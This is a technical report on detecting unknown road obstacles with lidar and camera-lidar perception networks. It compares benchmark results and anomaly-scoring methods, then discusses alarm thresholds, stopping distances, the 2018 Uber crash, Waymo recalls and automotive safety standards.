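An unknown object's position is much less uncertain with lidar than with a camera, because laser pulses measure where its surface is, but the network can still mislabel it. In *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)*, Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues (2025) show an example in which their lidar network labelled a chair on a road as "other-vehicle" with high confidence. The network often labelled large anomalies as pedestrians or other vehicles, which fits the idea that an object's size affects which wrong label it gets.

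Distant objects are harder to detect because few pulses hit them. The lidar sensor used for STU has 128 beams spread over 45 degrees vertically. If it takes 1,024 measurements per turn, neighbouring pulses are about 6 cm apart at 10 m and 25 cm apart at 40 m. The front of a 0.6 m cube would then return about 95 points at 10 m, 24 at 20 m and 6 at 40 m.

No one appears to have published a test of a lidar or camera-lidar occupancy network on unknown objects. Zhang and colleagues took the real objects in VAA-STU from a lidar dataset but tested camera-based networks on them. The evidence on lidar therefore comes from networks that label individual laser points, and applying it to voxels requires some inference.

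### The STU dataset

Most anomalous objects in STU were deliberately placed on the road. On quiet, slow roads, two spotters watched for traffic while a third person placed buckets, chairs, ladders or stuffed animals in the car's path. If a vehicle approached, the team stopped recording and removed the object. Of the 70 drives with anomalies, 68 were staged this way, and the other two contain objects the team found on public roads, such as a bucket on a highway. The public validation set has 19 drives, and the test set has 51 drives with hidden labels.

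Nekrasov and colleagues also checked the miscellaneous objects in their training data, so that none of the test objects would be familiar. They excluded things like parking meters and utility boxes from scoring, because a network may have seen these in training without learning a label for them. The evaluation covers points within 50 m of the car and objects with at least five points.

Anomalous points are rare. *ReinSeg* (2026) counts 87,499 of them among the 193,879,969 points in the validation set, or about 45 in an average scan of 98,900 points. A detector that assigned random scores would have an average precision of 0.05%.

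The best original baseline was a deep ensemble of three copies of Mask4Former-3D, a lidar segmentation network. On the validation set it reached an AuROC of 90.93% but an average precision of only 6.94%. Precision was low because the ensemble had an FPR95 of 37.34%, which means that in an average scan, a threshold that catches 42 of the 45 anomalous points also flags about 36,900 normal ones.

The ensemble still did much better than the maximum logit of a single network, which had an average precision of 2.02%. Nekrasov and colleagues note that the maximum logit beats ensembles on photographs. They suggest that each lidar network assigns high confidence to its wrong labels, but the three networks disagree about some of them. Monte Carlo dropout, with 50 passes through part of one network, reached only 0.17%.

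### Making artificial outliers from road points

Li, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Energy Learning for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection*, train a network to recognise anomalies that they make out of road. Their algorithm, Point Raise, picks a patch of road with a radius of 0.25 to 0.75 m and lifts its points by 0.25 to 0.75 m. A lifted patch would look like a floating slab, so the algorithm also pulls the far points towards the sensor. A point at distance d moves to

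d′ = d · (d_min / d_max)^((d − d_min) / (γ(d_max − d_min)))

where d_min and d_max are the distances of the nearest and farthest points in the patch. With γ = 1, a patch stretching from 10 to 11 m collapses to a distance of 10 m, like the front of a box. With γ = 2, the value used in the main experiments, the far edge moves to about 10.5 m.

The network has a small extra branch with two logits for each known class, one for the class itself and one that stands for outliers. The anomaly score compares the two groups:

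ΔE = log(Σ exp(outlier logits) / Σ exp(known-class logits))

Unlike the ordinary energy score, ΔE stays the same when every logit rises by the same amount. Training lowers ΔE for normal points and raises it for the artificial outliers, with errors on the outliers weighted 100 times as heavily.

On the STU validation set, Relative Energy Learning reached an AuROC of 97.85% and an average precision of 10.68%. When Li and colleagues replaced the artificial outliers with unlabelled points from the training data, average precision fell to 1.52%. They also trained only the extra branch, leaving the rest of the network unchanged, and average precision was 4.04%. This was lower than the ensemble's 6.94%, but the approach would let an engineer add a detector without changing the labels a network assigns to known classes.

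A later method from the same group greatly improved these results. *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) shapes the artificial outliers with Perlin noise, a smooth random pattern from computer graphics. The algorithm lays this pattern over a patch of road, selects the 30% of points where the pattern is highest, raises them by up to 0.4 m, and keeps the largest connected cluster as the outlier.

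The method also uses unlabelled points, but more cautiously. Many of them belong to rubbish bins, parking meters and lamps, so a detector that treats them all as certain outliers may learn only to recognise bins. Training therefore raises their predicted outlier probability only to 0.9.

The anomaly score is

S = W · log(Σ exp(all logits) / Σ exp(known-class logits))

To correct for the very unequal class sizes in lidar data, a small attention module computes the weight W by comparing a point's logits with a learned vector for each class. W is always at least 1, so it can raise a point's score but never lower it.

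Without W, this formula equals log(1 + exp(ΔE)), which always increases with ΔE, so given the same logits it would rank points exactly as Relative Energy Learning does. Yet the newer method without W reached an average precision of 58.69% on the validation set, compared with 10.68% for Relative Energy Learning, so most of the improvement must come from the training.

The ablation tests on the validation set support this:

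| Training data for outliers | Weight W | Average precision (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled points only | Not stated | 2.09 |
| Unlabelled points and artificial outliers, both treated as certain | Not stated | 11.03 |
| Artificial outliers only | Yes | 67.10 |
| Artificial outliers and cautious use of unlabelled points | No | 58.69 |
| Artificial outliers and cautious use of unlabelled points | Yes | 74.24 |

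The artificial outliers clearly matter most. It is less clear why the Perlin shapes worked so much better than Point Raise, because the newer method also gave outlier points 10,000 times the weight of normal points, instead of 100 times, and the experiments do not separate the effects of the two changes.

The artificial outliers also resemble the test objects in that both are mostly low and stand on a road. Most objects in STU are less than a metre high. Training on such outliers prepares a detector well for debris, but a branch hanging over the lane or a pipe sticking out of a truck might be much harder to detect.

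### LIDO and learning only from known classes

*Learning to Identify Out-of-Distribution Objects for 3D LiDAR Anomaly Segmentation* (Mosco, Fusaro and Pretto, 2026) presents LIDO, which trains a network to keep the features of each known class close together, without using artificial outliers or unlabelled points. Like ProOOD, LIDO computes its prototypes from the training data, but it uses only points that the network labels correctly and gives more weight to those labelled with higher confidence.

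The network has two output heads. The first compares a point's feature vector f with every class prototype pₖ. The second produces another feature vector g, and training pushes the squared length of g above a threshold r = 5 for all known points. Leaving out a rescaling step, the score is

s = ½ [(1 − maxₖ cos(f, pₖ)) · H + max(0, 1 − ‖g‖² / r)]

where H is the softmax entropy divided by its largest possible value. Suppose a point on a mattress has a best cosine of 0.6, an H of 0.5 and a squared length of 2. Its score is ½(0.20 + 0.60) = 0.40. A road point with a cosine of 0.95, an H of 0.1 and a squared length of 6 scores 0.0025.

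The network is never trained on anomalies, so the method relies on unfamiliar points producing a weaker response and therefore a shorter g. On the STU validation set, the second head alone had an average precision of 16.67% but an FPR95 of 100%, so some anomalies evidently produce long vectors too. The first head alone reached an average precision of 14.82%, and the two together reached 27.53%, so they seem to catch partly different anomalies.

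### Results on the STU test set

The table gives the results on the 51 test drives. The last two columns use STU's 50% overlap rule. The last column follows from the published object recall and recognition quality, because recognition quality is the harmonic mean of object recall and precision.

| Method | Artificial outliers | AuROC (%) | FPR95 (%) | Average precision (%) | Objects found (%) | Predicted objects that are correct (%) |
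|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum logit | No | 84.53 | 81.49 | 0.95 | 26.14 | 1 |
| Deep ensemble | No | 86.74 | 58.05 | 5.17 | 16.75 | 8 |
| LIDO | No | 93.67 | 34.29 | 14.99 | – | – |
| Relative Energy Learning | Yes | 96.26 | 21.69 | 10.17 | 33.98 | 7 |
| Neural Distribution Prior | Yes | 99.26 | 3.30 | 61.31 | 25.58 | 40 |

Neural Distribution Prior is far ahead on every point-level measure, but it finds only about a quarter of the objects, slightly fewer than the maximum logit does. However, 40% of its predicted objects are correct, compared with 1% for the maximum logit. It may also have partly detected some of the objects counted as missed, because a strict overlap rule can reject a useful warning, such as one that flags only the back of a chair.

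LIDO has higher average precision than Relative Energy Learning, but Relative Energy Learning has fewer false alarms at 95% recall. The comparison is somewhat unfair to LIDO because Mosco and colleagues trained it only on SemanticKITTI, while Li's group also trained its two methods on a normal drive recorded with the sensor used for STU.

LIDO's advantage over the ensemble is almost entirely at short range, as Mosco and colleagues found on the validation set:

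| Distance from the car | Deep ensemble, average precision (%) | LIDO, average precision (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10 m | 7.63 | 40.77 |
| 10–20 m | 8.49 | 44.07 |
| 20–30 m | 3.42 | 5.51 |
| 30–40 m | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| 40–50 m | 0.03 | 0.02 |

At 50 km/h, a car that reacts after one second and brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 30 m to stop. LIDO therefore works best at distances where the car can slow down or steer but may not have room to stop. Average precision also falls when anomalous points become rarer, so part of the decline with distance would occur even if the scores separated anomalous from normal points equally well at every distance. Neural Distribution Prior has a high overall score, but its results would need to be broken down by distance to judge whether it would help a car stop in time.

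LIDO's lead also depends on the sensor. Mosco and colleagues inserted 3D models of household objects into real scans from nuScenes, a driving dataset recorded with a 32-beam lidar. With one object per affected scan, LIDO's average precision was 6.79%, compared with 18.34% for the ensemble. LIDO's mIoU on known classes was 12 points below that of a standard network. However, LIDO took 38 milliseconds per scan, while the ensemble took 287 milliseconds even with its three networks running in parallel.

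### Real obstacles in rain, snow and darkness

STU contains only clear daytime scenes. *DriveOSS*, published in October 2026, contains 12,661 frames from 52 drives in clear, night-time, cloudy, rainy and snowy conditions. The recording car carried a 128-beam lidar and six cameras. The unknown objects are real and include cardboard boxes, office chairs, ladders, shopping carts and bicycle helmets. Annotators marked an object outside the 19 known classes as an outlier if it stood on or right beside a drivable surface or sidewalk curb. They excluded permanent roadside objects, such as benches and bus shelters, from the evaluation.

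All the networks trained on normal scenes from DriveOSS and two other datasets. On the test scenes, LIDO had the best AuROC (91.70%) and the lowest FPR95 (32.66%), but its average precision was only 4.44%. Mask4Former-3D reached an average precision of 12.57% with RbA ("rejected by all"), which gives a point a high score if the network assigns it to none of the known classes. But its FPR95 was 100%, because it scored some obstacles very high and others so low that no useful threshold could catch 95% of the anomalous points.

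The benchmark also evaluates the labels produced when points that score above a fixed threshold are marked as outliers. Each method's threshold is set to catch 95% of the anomalous points in the validation scenes.

LIDO had an IoU of 1.07% on unknown objects. IoU is close to precision when recall is high, so about 92 of every 93 flagged points were normal. These false alarms replaced so many correct labels that mIoU on known classes fell from 40.99% to 22.98%.

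The loss in IoU varied greatly between classes. IoU fell only from 96.77% to 93.97% for buildings, but from 58.62% to 17.06% for bicyclists and from 70.31% to 0.16% for traffic signs. A detector with an AuROC above 90% removed most of the correct labels from some of the objects that matter most for planning. With a stricter threshold, it would remove fewer correct labels but miss more obstacles.

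These results provide limited evidence about bad weather, because clear-weather scenes contain 77% of the anomalous points in the test set, while snowy scenes contain 8% and rainy scenes 6%. A method could fail completely in snow and still keep most of its overall score. The benchmark does not include Relative Energy Learning or Neural Distribution Prior, so their strong results on STU have yet to be tested in these conditions.

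### Choosing a post-hoc score for lidar

No post-hoc score won across all the networks in DriveOSS. The table shows the best of five scores for each network, first by AuROC and then by average precision:

| Network | Sensors | Best AuROC (%) | Best average precision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| P3Former | Lidar | RbA, 89.80 | RbA, 3.53 |
| LCPS | Lidar | Entropy, 79.76 | Entropy, 1.38 |
| Mask4Former-3D | Lidar | Maximum softmax probability, 79.43 | RbA, 12.57 |
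| LCPS | Lidar and camera | Entropy, 78.67 | RbA, 1.75 |
| Mask4Former-3D | Lidar and camera | Maximum softmax probability, 70.38 | Maximum softmax probability, 7.11 |

An anomaly score that works well with one model can do worse than chance with another. RbA had an AuROC of 89.80% with P3Former but 45.43% with the camera-lidar version of Mask4Former-3D. Maximum softmax probability had an AuROC of 79.43% with the lidar version of Mask4Former-3D but 26.35% with P3Former, which means that P3Former usually gave higher maximum probabilities to anomalies than to normal points.

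An engineer therefore can't choose a score based on someone else's benchmark. Testing all five on the network being used takes little computation, since each adds at most 0.25 milliseconds per frame.

### Adding cameras to lidar

A camera can show the colour and texture of an object that returns only six laser points, so combining the sensors should help. In DriveOSS, it consistently helped only with known classes on ordinary scenes. The table compares two networks with and without camera input:

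| Measure | LCPS, lidar only (%) | LCPS with camera (%) | Mask4Former-3D, lidar only (%) | Mask4Former-3D with camera (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mIoU, ordinary validation scenes | 51.94 | 54.05 | 34.98 | 48.44 |
| mIoU, test scenes with anomalies | 33.75 | 34.00 | 31.11 | 28.46 |
| AuROC with entropy | 79.76 | 78.67 | 78.38 | 66.85 |
| AuROC with energy | 46.92 | 74.94 | 70.77 | 47.27 |

Adding camera input raised the mIoU of Mask4Former-3D by 13.46 points on ordinary scenes but lowered its AuROC and average precision with all five anomaly scores. For LCPS, the effect on AuROC was mixed, and average precision rose with every score but never exceeded 1.75%. DriveOSS suggests that features optimised for recognising known classes do not necessarily separate unknown objects from known ones. Cameras may also make a network more sensitive to unfamiliar lighting and surroundings.

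This is a limited test of what cameras can contribute. Although the car had six cameras, both networks received only the front image, so they had only lidar data for obstacles beside or behind the car. The camera branch of Mask4Former-3D also used a small image network, ResNet-18.

An experiment by Nekrasov and colleagues suggests that the images contain useful information. They ran four camera-based anomaly detectors on the front images of STU's validation set and scored them at the laser points within the camera's view. Average precision ranged from 26.63% to 37.12%, while the lidar ensemble reached 6.94% over the full circle around the car. These figures are not directly comparable because the two areas contain different scenes and different shares of anomalous points, but the gap is large enough that cameras probably do add information. The poor results in DriveOSS may reflect how these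 networks combine the sensors.

DriveOSS compares separately trained networks, so some of the differences between them could come from training. A fairer test would change only the camera input. *ReinSeg* does this on STU by comparing its full method with a lidar-only version that uses the same encoder and anomaly score.

### From laser points to voxels

An engineer can apply a point detector to an occupancy grid by scoring each voxel from the laser points inside it. Using the highest point score risks false alarms at close range. On an upright surface 10 m away, a voxel 0.2 m wide contains about ten points. At 95% recall on the STU validation set, Neural Distribution Prior wrongly flags 1.43% of normal points. If these errors were independent, 13% of normal ten-point voxels would contain at least one false alarm. Errors on neighbouring points are probably related, which would reduce that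 figure, but the mean or median score would still be safer.

At long range, many of an object's voxels have no points to score. A cube 0.6 m on a side fills 27 voxels of 0.2 m, nine of which face a sensor directly in front of it. At 40 m, about six laser points hit that face, so at least three of the nine voxels are empty in the input. The 18 voxels behind them receive no points at any distance. A detector could extend the scores from voxels with points to neighbouring voxels that the occupancy network marks as part of the same object, but this depends on the network completing an unfamiliar shape correctly.

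Lidar could also help detect objects that an occupancy network marks as empty space, which OccOoD and EchoOOD can't flag. A simple rule would treat a voxel as occupied if it contains several laser returns, whatever the network predicts. Rain, snow and exhaust also reflect laser pulses, so the rule would probably have to require returns in successive scans.

Training an occupancy network with artificial outliers would take more work than training a segmentation network with them, because point labels are not enough. The occupancy network also needs labels for the outlier's hidden side and the space behind it. A real object blocks the laser and leaves a shadow on the road, an effect that Li and colleagues note their Perlin shapes do not explicitly model. Because an occupancy network learns to fill in such shadows, it might learn to recognise artificial outliers by their missing shadows and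 then overlook real outliers.

The DriveOSS team plans to extend its dataset to occupancy prediction, with voxels for free space, known classes and unknown objects. That would let researchers test these ideas on real obstacles.

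## Setting the alarm threshold and the vehicle's response

An anomaly score makes a car safer only if the car acts on it. Software has to turn the scores into objects, judge which are real and in the car's path, and choose a response. Zhang and colleagues evaluated anomaly maps, and *DriveOSS* evaluates each frame on its own, so their results do not show how well a complete system, from anomaly score to braking, would work. Simple arithmetic can still show which steps are likely to cause problems.

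### Fixing the threshold on separate drives

Engineers should choose the threshold on whole drives that are used for neither training nor final testing. If they choose it on the test drives, it will fit the false alarms on those drives and the reported results will look too good. Some of the drives used to set the threshold should be ordinary ones, for counting false alarms, and others should contain placed objects, for measuring recall. Scores also have to be comparable between scenes, so EchoOOD's rescaling within each scene would have to be removed first.

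For a vehicle, it makes more sense to set the threshold by how many false alarms are tolerable, and report the resulting recall, than to fix the recall and accept whatever false alarms follow. *DriveOSS* fixes recall at 95%, and the threshold this required for the lidar network P3Former with maximum softmax probability left an IoU of 0.03% for road. A planner would have treated nearly the whole road as an unknown object. If the recall at a tolerable false-alarm rate is too low, the car needs a better detector or more restricted operating conditions.

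Showing that false alarms are rare takes a lot of driving. If they occur independently at a rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). This falls to 5% when λ is about 3/T, so it takes 30 hours without a false alarm to show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below one per 10 hours. Thirty hours on one short route would be much weaker evidence, because the car would keep passing the same objects and the results of each pass would not be independent.

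### Grouping voxels into objects

A simple way to form objects is to join flagged voxels that touch at a face, edge or corner, then discard groups below a minimum size. Suppose a scene has 100,000 occupied voxels on flat surfaces, where each voxel touches eight others, and the detector wrongly flags 0.1% of them at random. That gives 100 false voxels and, on average, about 0.4 touching pairs, so a minimum size of two would remove almost all the false voxels.

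Errors are usually clustered. When ProOOD wrongly flags hidden background, for instance, a patch of neighbouring voxels can score highly. A larger minimum cluster size would remove more of these patches, but also small objects and objects that the network reconstructs poorly. Joining voxels across a gap of one empty voxel would help with broken-up objects.

Two thresholds can work better than one. The software might detect an object only where a voxel scores above 0.8, then extend the object to connected voxels that score above 0.5. This would capture all of a box whose voxel scores range from 0.55 to 0.85, but would raise no alarm for a bush whose voxels all score 0.7.

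### Waiting for several frames

SGN with ProOOD runs at 7 frames per second, so one new false object per 1,000 frames means about 25 per hour, or one every 2 km at 50 km/h. Few passengers would accept a car that braked for each one.

The software can wait until an object appears in several frames before raising an alarm. It uses the car's motion to convert positions into fixed road coordinates, then checks for an object near the same place in the next frame. If errors in different frames were independent, a false object would have at most a 1-in-1,000 chance of a match in each later frame. Requiring three frames in a row would then reduce 25 false alarms per hour to about one every 40,000 hours.

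In practice, the same error tends to recur from frame to frame. At 50 km/h the car moves only 2 m between frames, so the same bush appears from nearly the same angle. If a false object has an 80% chance of reappearing in each following frame, 64% of false objects last for three frames, and requiring three frames before an alarm leaves 16 alarms per hour. Requiring five frames leaves 10, and requiring ten leaves 3. At a red light, nearly identical images could make a false object persist until the light changes.

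Requiring the object to persist over several metres of travel, so that the viewpoint changes, may help. Agreement from a second type of sensor would probably help more, as long as the two sensors do not make the same mistakes.

Requiring a detection to persist across frames also lowers recall. If a detector has a 70% chance of finding a real object in each frame, independently of the other frames, it has only a 34% chance of finding it in three given consecutive frames. Requiring detections in any three of five frames instead raises this to 84%. Misses may not be independent, however, so an object the network misses in one frame may go undetected for much of the approach.

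### How far ahead the car has to see

Waiting uses up stopping distance. For a car travelling at speed v that reacts after a delay t and brakes at a constant rate a, the distance is

d = vt + v² / (2a)

The table uses a delay of 0.5 s and a deceleration of 6 m/s², which is firm braking on a dry road. A three-frame rule adds two frame intervals, or 0.29 s.

| Speed (km/h) | Distance during the delay (m) | Braking distance (m) | Total (m) | Total with the three-frame rule (m) |
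|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 4 | 6 | 10 | 12 |
| 50 | 7 | 16 | 23 | 27 |
| 80 | 11 | 41 | 52 | 59 |
| 100 | 14 | 64 | 78 | 86 |

At 7 frames per second, half a second leaves little time to respond. An object may appear just after the camera takes an image, so the camera won't capture it until the next one, 0.14 s later. If processing takes another 0.14 s, about 0.2 s remains for planning and for the brakes to respond. The networks in *DriveOSS* take between 0.051 and 0.180 s per frame on an RTX 4090 graphics card.

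The SemanticKITTI grid ends 51.2 m ahead of the car. Even if a detector worked perfectly up to that distance, the car could stop in time only from speeds up to about 79 km/h, or 74 km/h with the three-frame rule. From 100 km/h, it would hit the object at about 65 km/h.

Detection may stop being useful well short of the edge of the grid. LIDO's average precision on the STU validation set dropped sharply beyond 20 m, and a car that first detects an object at 20 m must be travelling at 46 km/h or less to stop in time. The car's speed limit should therefore depend on the distance up to which object recall is good enough.

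### Choosing a response

Most false objects far from the planned path matter little. The SemanticKITTI grid covers 51.2 by 51.2 m of ground, and a corridor 3 m wide takes up about 6% of it. If they were spread evenly, looking only inside the corridor would reduce 25 false objects per hour to 1.5.

But a corridor of fixed width is too narrow for anything that moves. In the two seconds a car at 50 km/h takes to cover 28 m, a dog trotting at 2 m/s covers 4 m. The corridor should therefore widen with distance to allow for how far an unknown object could move before the car arrives.

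The right response depends on how likely the object is to be real. Let p be that probability, B the harm that a response prevents if the object is real, and C the cost of responding to a false one. Responding is worthwhile if pB is greater than (1 − p)C, which means

p > C / (B + C)

Suppose B is 100 and the loss from slowing down needlessly is 1. The loss from a needless emergency stop is higher, say 20, because another car might hit the vehicle from behind. The vehicle should then slow down if p exceeds 1% and make an emergency stop if p exceeds 17%.

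Suppose a real unknown object lies in the car's path once every 10 hours, and the detector finds 95% of such objects. With 25 false objects per hour, the probability p that an alarm is real is only 0.4%, so even slowing down isn't worthwhile. With the 1.5 false objects per hour that remain inside the corridor, p is 6%, so the car should slow down but not stop hard. Slowing from 50 to 30 km/h reduces the stopping distance from 23 to 10 m and gives the detector more frames to confirm or drop the alarm.

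An engineer can estimate p, the probability that the object behind an alarm is real, by grouping past alarms by raw anomaly score and counting how many in each group were real. This step is needed because a raw score of 0.06 does not mean a 6% chance that the object is real. Test drives contain far more anomalies than ordinary roads, so the engineer also has to correct the counts for how rare real objects are on ordinary roads.

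At higher speeds, steering can need less room than stopping. If the car accelerates sideways at a rate s for half the manoeuvre and then reverses that acceleration, moving sideways by y takes

T = 2√(y / s)

Steering around an object with a 2 m sideways shift takes 1.6 s at a lateral acceleration of 3 m/s². Including the half-second delay, the car travels about 59 m during this manoeuvre at 100 km/h, compared with 78 m to stop. At 50 km/h, steering takes 30 m, which is longer than the stopping distance, so braking is better. Steering also depends on the occupancy network being right about the space next to the object.

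Remote help is too slow for the initial response, since a car at 50 km/h covers 139 m in ten seconds. A remote operator is more useful after the car has stopped, for example to confirm that the object blocking the lane is a plastic bag.

### Treating every occupied voxel as an obstacle

A much simpler fallback is to have the planner avoid everything the network marks as occupied, whatever its label or anomaly score. The car will then brake for a box mislabelled as a motorcycle even if the anomaly detector fails. This preserves the original advantage of occupancy prediction. Any vehicle that uses voxel labels should probably have this rule.

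The planner can't avoid every occupied voxel, because road and sidewalk voxels are occupied too. If it exempts these voxels by label, it will drive over a box mislabelled as road. Exempting voxels by height above the estimated ground avoids this problem, but can miss a plank 0.1 m thick, because the plank can share a 0.2 m voxel with the road surface.

The planner still cannot react to objects marked as empty, but partial detection may be enough. In the example from Zhang and colleagues, SGN marked a few voxels of a piece of clothing as occupied. A planner that avoided all occupied voxels could react to these, unless it filtered out objects that small as noise.

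The fallback also makes the car brake for harmless things, such as a plastic bag or steam. To ignore a bag but stop for a rock of the same size, the planner needs information about what the object is, which brings back the risk of a wrong label.

Finally, even if the vehicle avoids the space an object occupies now, it still has to predict where the object will be in two seconds. A wrong label can make that prediction wrong, for instance if the planner predicts that a person labelled "pole" will stand still. Predictions can also be wrong for other reasons. In December 2023, a Waymo robotaxi in Phoenix hit a pickup truck that was being towed backwards. The recall in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013*, filed with the US road safety regulator NHTSA, concerned incorrect prediction of another vehicle's motion.

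An anomaly score is still useful alongside the fallback, because it can indicate when a forecast based on the object's label may be unreliable. For a flagged object, the planner could use the measured velocity instead and leave extra room for sudden movement.

### The 2018 Uber crash

On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, detected a pedestrian 5.6 seconds before hitting and killing her, but did not brake for her. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the crash from the car's data. Uber's software tracked whole objects using lidar, radar and cameras, and classified them as vehicles, pedestrians, bicyclists or "other". A planner that relies on voxel labels could make similar mistakes, although the crash is not evidence about occupancy networks.

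The woman was walking across the road and pushing a bicycle. The software interpreted her as follows:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Static |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between static and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static |
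| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Each time the label changed, the software stopped using the woman's earlier positions to predict her path, so it kept losing the evidence that she was moving towards the car's lane. It treated objects labelled "other" as static and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path. An "unknown" label can therefore make a car less cautious if the planner handles it badly.

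The software recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. The car travelled about 19 m during that second, and the software did not alert the operator when the delay began.

By then, the system's maximum braking of 7 m/s² could not have prevented the collision, and Uber had not designed the system to brake hard just to make a collision less severe. Even so, full braking after a half-second delay would have reduced the impact speed from 63 to about 50 km/h. This estimate ignores the system's limit on how quickly braking could build up.

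Uber later changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its label changes and to brake hard even when braking can only make a crash less severe. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told investigators that the new software would have started controlled braking more than four seconds before impact.

The software was only part of the problem. The operator was streaming a television show on a phone and looked away from the road for most of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB also listed inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of operators among the contributing factors.

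### Waymo's recalls

Waymo's recall over utility poles is a case in which the perception system assigned a solid object too little importance. On May 21, 2024, a Waymo car with no passengers hit a wooden pole in a Phoenix alley while pulling over at low speed. No one was hurt. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), which covers 672 vehicles, Waymo listed four conditions that together could lead to such a collision:

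- The pole stood within the road boundaries, and the map had no hard road edge between it and the drivable surface.
- The perception system gave the pole a low "damage score".
- The pole was in the car's intended path.
- No other object nearby would have made the car react.

The filing does not define the damage score, but it presumably estimates how harmful a collision with the object would be. A planner needs a score like this to drive through steam or over a plastic bag. The pole case shows the danger of letting one such estimate make the planner ignore an obstacle. Waymo updated the software and the map so that a hard road edge separates poles from the drivable surface.

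The blog post *The Waymo Utility Pole Crash* (2024) asks how low damage scores for poles got through peer review, simulation and road testing. It suggests that the car could probably drive down the middle of the alley without trouble, and that the problem appeared only when it pulled over. Tests of an anomaly response should therefore include turning, parking and pulling over, because these maneuvers can suddenly put an ignored object in front of the car.

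NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) describes 16 collisions between Waymo vehicles and chains, gates and similar barriers from December 2022 to December 2024, none of which caused injuries. Waymo attributed them to how its system detected or responded to the barriers, without separating the two. A chain would be hard for an occupancy network to detect even if the network didn't have to classify it, because it fills only a tiny part of each voxel it passes through.

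On April 20, 2026, an unoccupied Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, but its response was too weak: it slowed down and kept going. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). As an interim remedy, it restricted when and where the cars could drive, to keep them away from fast roads that were likely to flood. Treating occupied voxels as obstacles would not help much in this case, because a flat sheet of water can look like part of the road surface.

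Avoiding one hazard can also lead a car into another. On May 18, 2026, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes closed for construction. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo said the cars had put too much priority on avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. An occupancy network could detect every cone correctly and still mark the gaps between them as free space, so the planner also has to treat the lane behind a row of cones as closed.

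*Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports at least eight similar incidents between October 1 and November 6, when Waymo updated its software to reduce exposure to closed lanes. A few days later, three more cars entered lanes closed off with cones. Waymo then issued another recall over closed freeway lanes, days after California had barred its cars from freeways (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*).

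## Making the safety case

Before a company can put passengers in a driverless car, it has to show that the car is acceptably safe. It usually does this with a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the car is acceptably safe for a stated use. An argument about anomalies also has to cover objects the team hasn't thought of.

### What the standards require of perception

ISO 26262, the main safety standard for car electronics, deals with hazards caused by faults, such as a broken camera cable or a software bug. A network can label a box "motorcycle" without any such fault, if every part works as designed but the design is not good enough. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards caused by inadequate design under the name "safety of the intended functionality".

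ISO 21448 classifies driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the engineers know about them. Once someone lists a mattress on the road, it becomes a known hazardous scenario, and engineers can test it, improve the network or restrict where the car drives. Objects that nobody has listed fall under unknown hazardous scenarios, which the team has to search for until the remaining risk is acceptable. An anomaly monitor can help with both. It can slow the car for the mattress, and its logged alarms can add new objects to the list, although the log will not contain objects that the monitor missed.

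ISO/PAS 8800, a publicly available specification (PAS) published in December 2024, builds on both standards to cover AI in road vehicles. It addresses the training data, testing and monitoring of AI components, and the argument that their errors don't make the vehicle unsafe. For an occupancy network, this raises the question of what happens when the input contains something the training data did not. ISO sells the full text of all three documents and offers only summaries and short previews for free.

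UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous vehicles first published in 2020, centers on the safety case. It is free to read online after registration. The standard lists topics the safety case must address and requires safety performance indicators, which are measurements that show when a claim is no longer true. For an anomaly monitor, one indicator could be the share of unknown objects that it flags too late for the car to stop.

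None of these standards sets a minimum AuROC or recall for anomaly detection. The manufacturer has to choose a figure and defend it.

### What the law requires in December 2026

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets binding rules for driverless vehicles that operate in predefined areas or on fixed routes, and for automated valet parking. The driving system must respond appropriately to obstacles such as debris and lost cargo. If an obstacle appears suddenly, the system must brake or steer to avoid any reasonably foreseeable collision. The regulation doesn't require the system to identify the obstacle, so a car that misclassifies a box as a motorcycle but stops for it could still comply.

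The regulation also covers hazards that occur without a fault, and gives "false/missed detection" as an example. Manufacturers define their own acceptance criteria, taking into account accident data, the performance of careful human drivers and the state of the art. They must describe the uncertainty of the test results in their application, so they can't simply report that a detector found every object in a small test.

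*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (European Commission, 2026), an amendment, adds obstacle tests for valet parking. Until now, the EU has capped driverless vehicles at 1,500 registrations per type per year, and it plans to lift the cap for valet parking first. In the tests, an assessor places the "smallest relevant object" in the car's path, for example behind a curve or at the top of a ramp. This object is defined as the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect, and the manufacturer specifies it. A system could therefore pass with a child-sized dummy and still miss a toolbox. A separate clause requires the car to avoid all collisions with obstacles in its path, with no stated minimum size, but the listed tests provide little evidence that it can avoid the smallest ones.

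A United Nations forum approved global rules for automated driving systems on June 24, 2026, but they are not yet in force. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that they were expected to take effect in about a month. The rules consist of two documents with different legal effects, as Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains. UN Regulation No. 185 will bind the countries that apply it, such as the EU members and Japan. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is a template that countries including the United States and China can write into their own law.

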